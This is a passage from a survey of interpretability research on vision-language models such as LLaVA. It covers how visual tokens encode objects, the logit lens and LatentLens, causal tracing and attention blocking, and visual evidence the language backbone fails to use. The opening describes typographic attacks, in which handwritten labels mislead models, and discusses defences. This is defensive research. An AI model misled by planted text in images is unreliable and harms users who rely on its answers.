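Westerhoff and colleagues tested models on photographs of objects next to handwritten notes, and found that the notes misled generative models as well as contrastive ones. The choice of image encoder affected how vulnerable a generative model was, and using a larger language model reduced the problem. Since a larger language model doesn't change what the encoder supplies, the patch vectors probably contain enough information about the object for a better language model to answer correctly.

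Some defences developed for CLIP don't transfer to generative models. Hufe and colleagues' method, for example, protects only the class token, which LLaVA discards. Removing information about text from the patch vectors would be a poor solution for a chatbot, because users also ask it to read signs and labels. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 58.2% on TextVQA, which consists of questions about writing in images. A chatbot shown an apple labelled "iPod" has to identify both the object and the word, and work out which one the user is asking about.

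### Newer encoders, and models without one

The generative models in the MMVP comparison date from 2023, so their scores don't describe the models of 2025 and 2026. Developers have since changed the encoder in several ways. For example, Google's Gemma 3, released in 2025, uses SigLIP instead of CLIP. SigLIP did better than OpenAI's CLIP on the MMVP patterns and on typographic attacks, so models that use it should inherit milder versions of these faults. But on the broader tests in Yang and colleagues' comparison, SigLIP 2 did modestly better than OpenAI's CLIP.

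Some developers also keep training the encoder together with the backbone. A later LLaVA model with a 13-billion-weight backbone starts from OpenAI's CLIP but updates CLIP's weights, at a tenth of the learning rate that LLaVA-1.5 used in its second stage. This training adjusts the encoder directly to reduce errors in the written answers, so the patch vectors can gain details that captions never required. Neurons and features identified in the original CLIP may change as a result.

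Another approach is to use more of CLIP's layers. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) takes vectors from every fourth layer of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, instead of only the second-to-last layer, and uses learned gates to control how they enter the backbone. An analysis of this model has to cover several CLIP layers at once.

Other models have no separate image encoder. In Fuyu-8B, which Adept released in 2023, a single matrix maps the pixels of each patch directly into a transformer that also processes the text. Fuyu-8B therefore can't inherit faults from CLIP, but it also gives researchers no separate image network to study. Interpretability researchers have been slow to study models outside the usual design. In their 2025 survey, Lin and colleagues left out unified models, which both interpret and generate images, because they knew of no mechanistic studies of them.

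Developers of the leading closed models disclose little about how their models take in images. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, gave no details of the model's architecture. Outside researchers can give such a model the MMVP questions and count its mistakes, but they can't trace those mistakes to an image encoder they know nothing about.

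## What do visual tokens represent inside the language model?

Visual tokens carry information about the part of the image they come from, and researchers can describe much of it in words. In LLaVA-1.5, the language model identifies a small object mostly from the tokens that cover it and those next to it. The number of visual tokens that seem to match a word depends on which text vectors researchers compare them with. These comparisons only measure resemblance, and few experiments have tested whether the language model uses the information the words describe.

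In most generative models, the image comes before the question, and tokens can attend only to earlier positions. As *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, visual tokens therefore contain no information about the question. The token for an image patch showing a dog has the same vector whether the user asks about the breed or the weather.

### Neurons that turn image content into words

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies the version of Merullo and colleagues' system in which a single trained matrix joins BEIT, the encoder trained without text, to GPT-J. GPT-J was trained only on text and its weights stayed fixed, so any of its neurons that connect images with words must have formed during that training.

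Schwettmann and colleagues first checked whether the matrix already turns image patches into words. For each patch, they found the five words whose input vectors in GPT-J were most similar to the patch's vector. On CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a text matches an image, these words averaged 19.17, about the same as the words nearest to random vectors (19.22) and well below nouns from human captions (27.89). The researchers concluded that the translation into words happens inside GPT-J.

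To find the neurons involved, they estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the first noun in the caption that the system wrote:

$$g_{k,c}=Z_p^k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_p^k}$$

Here $Z_p^k$ is the value of neuron k at image position p, and $y_c$ is GPT-J's score for the noun c. The estimate is high only if the neuron's value is large and a small change in it would noticeably change the noun's score.

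A neuron in GPT-J adds a vector to the residual stream, and applying the model's final output layer to that vector shows which words the neuron makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14, which was active on pictures of horses, made "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" more likely. For only about half of the high-scoring neurons were the results mostly real words rather than fragments or symbols. Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

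Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of GPT-J's MLP neurons, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect, so the method finds neurons that matter for the caption. But the scores estimate each neuron's effect on that noun, not how well the words associated with the neuron fit the image, so the experiment is weaker evidence that each neuron works by promoting those words.

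Schwettmann and colleagues use the term "multimodal neurons" for neurons that respond to image content and make related words more likely. These differ from the multimodal neurons in CLIP, which respond to both a photograph of a thing and its written name.

### Features learned from text that respond to images

In May 2024, Anthropic reported a similar link in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the model's middle layer. They trained them only on text, yet some features also activated on relevant images. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of the bridge.

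The autoencoders were trained only on text, but Sonnet could already process images. The finding therefore suggests that Sonnet represents some concepts in the same direction whether they come from text or an image. The evidence for images consists of examples rather than a measured rate.

Templeton and colleagues tested the features more thoroughly on text. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted each of four features. Passages with strong activations fitted well, but those with weak activations were often about related things, such as other bridges or tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is misleading, because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations affect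 behaviour most. When they raised this feature to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

Studies of open models have looked more systematically for features shared by images and text. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained SAEs on a generative vision-language model and showed people the images and texts that activated randomly chosen features. The share of features with the same meaning in both rose from earlier to later layers. The same was true of ordinary neurons, which were only slightly harder to interpret than the SAE features.

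*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the 1% of SAE features in LLaVA-1.5 that were most active on images of an ImageNet class with the 1% most active on text about that class. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined. The paper calls this result preliminary, and some of the overlap could come from features that are active on almost any input.

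### Where an object's information sits

An image encoder mixes information between patches, so the token for a patch showing a dog may not encode that there is a dog. The language model might instead rely on the few outlier tokens that seem to hold information about the whole image and can be replaced by register tokens. Neo and colleagues tested both possibilities in LLaVA-1.5.

They chose photographs with few objects, in which the target object appeared once and covered about 2% to 4% of the image. They kept an image only if the model identified the object in the original but failed when noise covered it, which excluded objects the model could guess from the surroundings. Then they replaced some of the visual tokens with the average visual token from 50,000 other images. The average is a better substitute than zeros because visual tokens have much larger norms than word vectors, and the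 average keeps the input close to what the language model normally receives.

There were three tests. The model described the image, answered whether the object was present, and answered a specific question such as "What is on the bed?" This table shows how many answers that were correct before the replacement became wrong:

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Specific question |
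|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Outlier (register) tokens | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Tokens with the highest gradient scores | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The gradient scores estimate how much each token contributes to a "yes" answer, so tokens chosen by these scores are a strong baseline. Replacing 40 of them still did less damage than replacing about 33 tokens on and around the object. Replacing only the object's own tokens left most answers intact, so some of the information must also be in the neighbouring tokens.

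The backbone evidently doesn't depend on the outlier tokens to identify these objects, because replacing all of them did little harm. This holds even though the outlier tokens are few and replacing any three tokens might do little harm.

The first two LLaVA-1.5 columns may come from a small sample. Neo and colleagues collected 4,318 images, but their percentages for the object, outlier and gradient tokens are all multiples of 1/39. With only 39 images, the 95% confidence interval for the 71.8% figure would run from about 56% to 83%. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern. Replacing the object tokens and adjacent tokens removed the object from its descriptions in 82.9% of cases, compared with 7.6% for outlier tokens and 8.5% for 40 random tokens.

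In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) also found that LLaVA-1.5 can do without many of its visual tokens. About 40% of these tokens are nearly the same for every image. Some of them are outliers from CLIP or receive a lot of attention in the backbone. Others, about 30% of all visual tokens, receive little attention, and Fan and colleagues call them dead. Removing the dead tokens raised the average score on a set of benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of the remaining tokens lowered it to 50.1.

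### Reading visual tokens with the logit lens

Neo and colleagues next tried to find out what the tokens contain. They used the logit lens, which applies the backbone's final output layer to a vector from an earlier layer. For a vector $h_i^l$ at position i and layer l, it returns the vocabulary entry with the highest score in

$$W_U\,h_i^l$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that normally produces the scores for the next word. There was little reason to expect this to work on visual tokens, because LLaVA's training never asked for a word at an image position.

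In the later layers, however, many tokens gave words that fitted their patch. Tokens over a patterned sweater gave "swe", "diam" and "cross", apparently for "sweater", "diamond" and the shape of the pattern. Neo and colleagues measured this on 170 photographs with fairly large objects. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the tokens over the object gave its category name. On average, the best layer was 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5%, and the best layer was again late, at 25.1 of 29.

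Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises these percentages, but accepting only the category name lowers them, because a token that gives "gaze" for a face would count as a failure.

Neo and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, over about ten layers at a time, to see when the backbone uses the information. They used 100 specific questions and measured performance at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Performance was 100% without blocking.

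| Attention blocked | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From object and adjacent tokens to last position | 100% | 99% | 90% | 82% | 89% | 67% |
| From the other visual tokens to last position | 88% | 100% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 82% |
| From the other visual tokens to the image's bottom row | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last position draws on the object's tokens mainly from the middle layers onwards. Information from the rest of the image matters more in the early layers. For this task, the bottom row of the table shows no sign of an image summary in the last row of visual tokens, although it had been suggested earlier that the backbone collects one there.

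The model kept two thirds of its performance even when all direct attention from the object was blocked. Some information about the object must therefore reach the last position indirectly, perhaps through the words of the question.

### LatentLens compares visual tokens with words in context

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind spot in the logit lens. The output layer can decode only vectors in the form that the last layers produce, so if a token in layer 3 contains clear information in another form, the logit lens returns nonsense.

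Comparing visual tokens with the backbone's input word vectors has the opposite problem, because an input vector represents a word fragment before the backbone has processed its context. For example, "bank" has the same input vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, instead compare visual tokens with words that the backbone has already processed in a sentence. The method requires no training:

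1. Run about three million short image descriptions through the backbone as text. Save the vectors of the words in eight different layers, with at most 20 vectors per vocabulary entry in each layer.
2. Run an image through the whole model and take the vector of a visual token at any layer.
3. Compute its cosine similarity with all the saved vectors, including those from other layers.
4. Return the five most similar words, together with the sentences they came from.

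For a patch showing part of a tower, one result was "clocks" in the sentence "stone tower with gold clocks".

GPT-5 then judged whether the words fitted the image. It received the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words without their sentences. A word could be concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what the box shows) or global (present elsewhere in the image). The token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words fell into any of these categories. Krojer and colleagues compared GPT-5's judgments with their own ratings of 1,020 cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

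They tested 15 models. In nine of these, they joined one of three frozen image encoders to one of three frozen backbones and trained only the connector. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5. The averages over all models and layers were as follows:

| Method | What it compares a visual token with | Tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Output word vectors | 24% |
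| Input-embedding comparison | Input word vectors | 32% |
| LatentLens | Words in context, from several layers | 68% |

The standard is lenient, because a single word for something elsewhere in the photograph is enough to meet it. But the judge applied the same standard to all three methods, so leniency alone doesn't explain the difference between them. The candidate words may explain some of it. LatentLens picks from words that people used to describe photographs, while the other two pick from the whole vocabulary, which includes word fragments and punctuation. Even a poorly chosen word from a description of one photograph is more likely to fit another photograph than a poorly chosen entry from the whole vocabulary.

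Reducing the collection of saved vectors to a thousandth of its size lowered the share of interpretable tokens only from about 72% to 58% in the three models tested. Krojer and colleagues say that a smaller collection mainly makes the descriptions less precise. The modest drop also suggests that the judge often accepts quite general words.

Images of written words allow a stricter comparison, because the right answer is known. For an image of the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", as in "couches" and "couch potato". The logit lens uses the model's output layer, which is trained to predict the next word, so it can miss the word that the token itself represents.

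The backbone also matters. In the models Krojer and colleagues trained, comparison with input vectors worked for 34% to 62% of tokens when the backbone was OLMo, but for fewer than 20% when it was Qwen2. Schwettmann and colleagues' failure to find fitting words at the input of GPT-J is therefore not a general result. Their matrix may also have produced vectors that resemble words in context, a resemblance their test could not detect.

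### Early visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens also records which layer each matching text vector came from. Visual tokens entering the backbone tended to match text vectors from later layers rather than from the input. With OLMo and a SigLIP encoder, most of the closest matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16 whichever layer the visual token was in. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and they found it in all six existing models too.

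A plausible reason is that the early layers of a language model combine word fragments and use context to settle what a word means, while an image encoder has already processed each patch in the context of the whole picture. The encoder's output may therefore have more in common with text that has been through those layers.

Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Visual token vectors in LLaVA-1.5 are much longer than word vectors, so each layer's addition changes their direction less. In a made-up example, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 100 by only about 0.6 degrees. When they shrank the visual tokens to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them much more, and the model got worse at understanding images.

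They also trained versions of the model in which visual tokens skip the early layers. The average benchmark score was 52.7 for the ordinary model, 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5, and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. This shows that the language model can do without the first few layers' processing of the image.

Venhoff and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They froze CLIP and the language model Gemma 2 and trained a matrix to connect them. Because Gemma's weights had not changed, they could apply existing SAEs, trained on each layer's activations for text, to the visual tokens. They measured how well the SAEs' features could reconstruct a visual token and how many features this took. After excluding features that were active too often, they also had GPT-4o check whether the description of any of the three most active remaining features matched something in the image.

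All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens align with the backbone's text features only in the middle to late layers. However, each SAE was trained only on text from its own layer. If a visual token in layer 2 resembles text from layer 10, an SAE trained on layer 2 will reconstruct it badly. The two studies may therefore have found the same mismatch, although they used different models and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

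### Do the tokens need an encoder trained with text?

CLIP's training with captions probably doesn't explain why its output resembles text inside a language model. Krojer and colleagues tested three encoders, one of which, DINOv2, had learned from images alone. Its visual tokens were about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP. In almost all of the nine combinations of encoder and language model, 60% to 85% of visual tokens were interpretable in every layer.

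The encoder therefore doesn't have to learn from text for its output to resemble words in the backbone. The connector did learn from text, using detailed captions that averaged 167 words. The result suggests that DINOv2 already represents visual categories in a way that a small trained network can map onto the backbone's representation of words.

Caption quality differed much more. On a scale from 1 to 10, models with CLIP or SigLIP averaged 6.8, while those with DINOv2 averaged 4.4. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) also cites studies in which other encoders were harder than CLIP to connect to a language model. Merullo and colleagues' results for BEIT are consistent with this.

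The judge's lenient standard could hide such a difference. Both "animal" and "hippo" fit a patch showing a hippo, but a good caption needs "hippo". For images of written words, DINOv2's tokens gave general terms such as "screenshot", while CLIP's gave the words themselves. Training with captions seems to help an encoder preserve the distinctions that people put into words, even if a rough match doesn't require such training.

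### Objects, positions and colours without the vocabulary

Methods that return words are poorly suited to some visual information. For example, a token may encode that it comes from the upper left corner, but no single word stands for that position. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, November 2026) looked for such information without using the vocabulary.

The researchers ran 740 photographs through Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B with no accompanying question. They applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the visual tokens in every layer. ICA finds directions (axes) along which the tokens' scores are as statistically independent as possible. ICA uses no labels, so the researchers afterwards worked out what each axis represents from the 100 tokens that scored highest on it.

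An axis counted as object-selective if most of these tokens came from the same category of object, and as position-selective if they clustered within an area smaller than about one token. In Qwen3-VL, one axis was selective for broccoli, another for zebras, and another for the upper left of the image. Some axes were selective for a colour regardless of the object, though Kitano and colleagues give only examples of these.

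In all three models, object-selective axes were common in the early layers and became rarer towards the middle. They became more common again in the later layers of LLaVA and Gemma, but not in those of Qwen. Position-selective axes became much more common in Qwen's later layers and stayed fairly rare in the other two models. The models differ in many ways, including how they encode position, so the cause of these differences is unknown.

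The early object axes are consistent with the LatentLens results. They suggest that object information is already easy to separate in layers where the logit lens finds few fitting words. Even when the number of axes later falls, the information may remain, spread over several directions.

The general trends in Qwen held with different numbers of axes and random starting points, but individual axes could change. The study doesn't test the axes on new images or examine whether the model uses those axes.

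### Does the nearest word show what a token represents?

As with text labels for directions in CLIP, every vector has a nearest word, whether or not the word fits. Krojer and colleagues found this problem in the larger existing models. Only 33% to 35% of tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B counted as interpretable under LatentLens. In a November 2026 update, they traced the low values to "hub neighbours", a few text vectors that were closest to most visual tokens whatever the image showed.

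Invented vectors with two numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a token over a dog is (10, 1) and a token over a car is (10, −1). The large first number is common to all visual tokens. A text vector that shares it becomes a hub:

| Text vector | Cosine with the dog token | After subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| "of" (10, 0) | 0.995 | 0 |
| "dog" (3, 3) | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| "car" (3, −3) | 0.63 | −0.79 |

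The last column is computed after subtracting the average visual token from the dog token and the average text vector from each text vector, which is similar to how researchers correct for CLIP's modality gap. Krojer and colleagues also divided each number in the vectors by its typical spread. With this correction, roughly 50% to 80% of tokens were interpretable across the layers of the three models they tested it on. A visual token's nearest words can therefore be quite different depending on how researchers measure similarity.

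Closeness to text may even come partly from something unrelated to the image. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, found the directions in which caption vectors vary most. These were nearly the same for different collections of captions. They then removed these directions from each visual token v:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left((v-m)\cdot k_i\right)k_i$$

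where m is the average text vector and $k_1,\dots,k_k$ are the directions to remove. Afterwards, a linear classifier could identify the objects in an image more accurately from its visual tokens. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, though the descriptions also covered slightly fewer of the objects that were present. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share fell from 35.2% to 29.8% with no such loss.

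Saini and colleagues argue that training pushes visual tokens too close to text, so general patterns of language obscure what the image shows. Classification improved when they removed directions that made the tokens resemble text. Removing directions can't add information to a vector, so the improvement means only that the remaining information became easier to extract. But if the tokens become more useful when they are less like text, similarity to text is a poor measure of how much they represent.

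A word decoded from a visual token can also fit the image but have no effect on the answer. Neo and colleagues found that some background tokens in a picture of apples decoded to numbers, possibly the count of the apples. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in later layers. The language model may have produced the numbers itself rather than reading them from the image.

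Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether their descriptions predict what a model does. Neo and colleagues' replacement experiment shows that the tokens around an object matter, but replacing them removes all their information, including colour, texture and position. To show that a token represents a dog in a form the backbone uses, researchers would need to remove only the direction associated with "dog" and check that the model stops naming the dog but can still describe its colour. As a control, removing an unrelated direction of the same size should leave both answers unchanged.

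## How does a generative model get from the image to its answer?

In the LLaVA models that researchers have studied most, information about the image moves first to the positions of the question's words, then to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Several groups have tested this route by blocking it. Researchers know less about what the language-model backbone does along the way. It often gets simple visual questions wrong even when a probe can find the answer in its visual tokens, so a better image encoder alone may not fix these errors. Researchers have also traced individual features from image to answer, but tested those traces in an approximate copy of the model.

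### Causal tracing and attention blocking

Suppose a user shows LLaVA a photograph of the Space Needle and asks, "Which city is this building located in?" The word "Seattle" doesn't appear in the picture, so the model has to recognise the tower, retrieve its location, and move the result to the last token position.

Causal tracing looks for places in the network that can bring an answer back after researchers have spoiled the input. In text models, as *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) explains, they usually add random noise to the subject's vector, for example to "Canada" in "The capital of Canada is". Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that this works badly with images. The noise has to cover all 576 visual tokens as well as the words, and after that much damage it is hard to recover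 the answer. They changed the question instead:

1. Run the model on the photograph and the question. Save all the activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal" and run the model again. It no longer needs the photograph, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the second run, but copy in the saved output of an MLP or attention block at one position. Measure the probability again.
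4. Do this for every layer and position.

The effect of a block is

$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

In a hypothetical example, the probability is 0.80 in the first run and 0.02 in the second. If copying a block in layer 2 raises the second probability to 0.50, that block has an effect of 0.48. If copying a block in layer 20 raises it only to 0.03, the effect is 0.01.

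Attention blocking, also known as attention knockout, tests the connections between positions rather than the positions themselves. Only attention heads move information between positions, so researchers can block a connection by setting its attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights exactly zero. In the Space Needle example, they might stop the question's words from attending to any visual token in layers 0 to 8. If the probability of "Seattle" then fell from 0.80 to 0.32, the relative change would be (0.32 − 0.80)/0.80, or −60%.

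Tracing finds activity that is enough to restore an answer, while blocking finds connections that the model normally depends on. Blocking also makes each position take in more than usual through the connections that are left, because the remaining attention weights still have to add up to one.

### Where LLaVA looks up a fact

Basu and colleagues tested 9,700 factual questions about images. They use "constraint" to mean a phrase that the answer must fit. "This building" is a visual constraint, because it refers to something in the image, while "in 2006" is a textual one.

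For questions with only a visual constraint, the MLP blocks with the largest effects in LLaVA-7B were in layers 1 to 4. When its language model was given the same questions in words, without the rest of LLaVA, they were in layers 4 to 7. Copying a single layer had a clear effect in LLaVA, but in the language model at least five layers had to be copied at once. Questions that added a textual constraint, such as "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006?", involved both early and middle layers, and at least six had to be copied at a time.

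Basu and colleagues conclude that LLaVA retrieves facts from earlier layers than a text model does. However, their test can't locate any recognition that happens in LLaVA's visual tokens. These tokens can't attend to the question, so they are identical in both runs, and copying them from one to the other changes nothing. Early blocks at the position of "this building" may also score highly partly because copying them restores the information that the question is about the photograph.

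Their second experiment gives better evidence that these layers matter. They changed the output matrix of one early MLP block so that it would produce a chosen answer, while penalizing large changes to the matrix. For about 450 questions that LLaVA had got wrong, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was 0.76 when they rephrased the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Editing middle or late layers worked less well. So an early block can control a factual answer, but the edit doesn't prove that the original fact was stored there, since the procedure searches for whatever output produces the desired word.

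Basu and colleagues measured how much each position contributes to the others through attention during the model's normal activity, without intervening. In the first layer, about the last 36 visual tokens contributed most to the visual constraint. In layers 16 and 17, information moved from the constraint to the last position.

### From the image to the question, then to the last position

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked these routes in four LLaVA models. They used six types of question from GQA, with about 920 examples of each, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time. These are the approximate results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

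| Attention blocked | Where it mattered | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| From image to question | Layers 0–4 | −60% on average |
| From image to question | Around layer 10 | −21% on average for four question types, less for two |
| From question to last position | Middle layers | Up to −30% for questions such as "wood or metal?" |
| From image to last position | Hardly anywhere | Close to zero for most types |

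The two drops for the image-to-question route seem to involve different content. Zhang and colleagues separated the patches showing the objects named in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the second. They conclude that general information about the image reaches the question's words first, followed by details of the relevant objects. The first stage was weaker in the 7B model.

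The answer appears soon afterwards, at first in lower case. The logit lens at the last position showed the probability of the lower-case answer rising from near zero to between 20% and 70% in the middle layers. Later layers capitalized it, changing "wood" to "Wood", because LLaVA starts its answers with a capital letter.

Other work supports the idea that image information reaches the answer through the question. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that models store information about the whole image at the positions of the user's request, even when the request is just "describe the image". *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports that performance in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which also takes in sound, dropped sharply when pictures and sound were blocked from the question, but barely changed when they were blocked from the last position. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026)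 measured how much information about the answer comes only from the image and how much comes only from the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image-only information decayed over the layers while the text-only information rose sharply near the end, on all six tasks tested.

### Where the accounts disagree

Basu and colleagues suggest that the last visual tokens may summarise the image for the question. In their blocking experiment, Neo and colleagues found no sign of such a summary in the bottom row, which contains most of those tokens. Their replacement experiment showed that LLaVA needs the tokens around an object, wherever the object is in the image. The last tokens do receive strong attention, but that attention may contribute little to the answer.

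The studies also disagree about the direct route from the image to the last position. Zhang and colleagues found it negligible, but LLaVA-1.5 lost a third of its performance when Neo and colleagues blocked it for the object and adjacent tokens in all layers. Differences in the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Three of the six question types Zhang and colleagues used name the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", so the model can choose between them at the positions of those words. The one type with a slight direct effect includes open questions, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?", and Neo and colleagues also used open questions.

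A third difference is depth. Basu and colleagues found the key layers at the very start, while Zhang and colleagues found a second transfer around layer 10. Both findings can be right, because recalling where a landmark stands is a different task from checking what a door is made of.

### The same task as an image and as text

Models are usually better at counting words in a list than objects in a picture. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) looked for the reason by comparing circuits, sets of components that together perform a task. It used five tasks, each with a text version and an image version: counting, arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. For counting, the model saw either a list of words such as "car flower banana" or a picture of those things, followed by a question such as how many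 bananas there were.

For each attention head and MLP neuron, they estimated how much the answer would change if its activation were replaced with the one from a prompt with a different answer. The circuit was the smallest set of top-scoring components that preserved at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer when all other activations came from the other prompt. On average, circuits contained 7% of all components for text and 15% for images.

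Across Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B, the two circuits for a task shared only about 18% of their components, after correcting for chance. The overlap was near zero at the positions where the model processes the picture or list, 12% at the words of the question, and 38% at the last position.

Different components can still do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues tested for this by swapping parts between the image and text circuits. The part that handles the question and the part that produces the answer worked almost as well after a swap. Swapping the part that processes the picture or list worked no better than using random components. The model therefore seems to process images and text differently at first, then use the results in much the same way.

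They also found that visual tokens become similar to the matching text only in later layers, after much of the information has passed to other tokens. Krojer and colleagues' results may qualify this, since visual tokens in early layers can resemble text from the middle layers, a similarity that comparisons within the same layer miss.

To test whether late alignment hurts performance, Nikankin and colleagues took the visual tokens' vectors from a later layer and inserted them into an earlier one during a second run. With the best pair of layers they found, accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for facts in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 for mood in Pixtral. The extra processing might explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because the same procedure helped less with text prompts in about 79% of cases.

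In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue that a model answering a factual question about an image must form a representation of the person or building before it can recall facts about them. If that representation forms too late, the model may already be past the layers that normally recall facts. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the early layers Basu and colleagues identified. It also implies that supplying later vectors early should have produced more than the small gains seen in factual recall. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that processing at the question's token positions may also need to improve.

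### Information that the backbone does not use

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the visual information or failed to use it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well an image encoder performs alone and how well a language model performs using the same encoder. The study tested four encoders, each joined to Vicuna by a trained connector, on six tasks that need little knowledge beyond the picture.

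For tasks that match points between two pictures, the direct readout picks the candidate whose patch vector has the highest cosine similarity with the reference. For depth, the researchers trained a small network on the encoder's output. The generative model got the same pictures as multiple-choice questions. These are the results with CLIP:

| Task | CLIP alone | Model with CLIP | Same model, blank image |
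|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Same part of two similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Parts with the same use | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Matching art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

Guessing would give 25% on the three point-matching tasks and 50% on depth and art style. On most tasks, the model did about as well without the image as with it. The drop in accuracy from using an encoder by itself to using it inside a generative model was sharpest for DINOv2, which found the same point in two views 81.9% of the time by itself and 17.0% of the time inside a generative model.

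Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause. The visual tokens still supported good answers throughout the connector and most of the backbone, so the information was not lost on the way. Adding trained vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. They also fine-tuned the encoder, connector and backbone separately on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Fine-tuning the backbone produced the largest gains on most tasks and increased its attention to the marked points.

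The comparison favours the encoder in one respect, because the researchers give the readout the positions of the dots and a rule for comparing them, whereas the language model has to find the dots, read their letters and work out what to compare. The results show that the language model fails to carry out a procedure that the researchers performed for the encoder.

*Encoded but Unused* estimates how often this kind of failure causes errors about colour, material and shape. It tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 photographs with many objects. Its probe, VELens, applies the logit lens to the visual tokens over an object and compares the rank of the right word with those of its competitors. For example, a token scores 0.9 if "red" ranks above nine of ten other colours there. A small classifier combines the scores from all layers. Together with a second probe for the object itself,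 VELens separated correct from incorrect attributes with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Among the questions that the models got wrong, the probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. Because the probes make mistakes, the paper also derives a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence. If p is the share of errors in which the probes find nothing, and q is the same share after adding noise to the object, then

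$$p\ge(1-\mu)\,q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu\ge 1-\frac{p}{q}$$

The bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen rest on the assumption that the probes fail to find evidence at least as often when it is absent as when it is present but noisy. They would be too high if the probes often found evidence that wasn't there, for instance by detecting a banana and predicting yellow.

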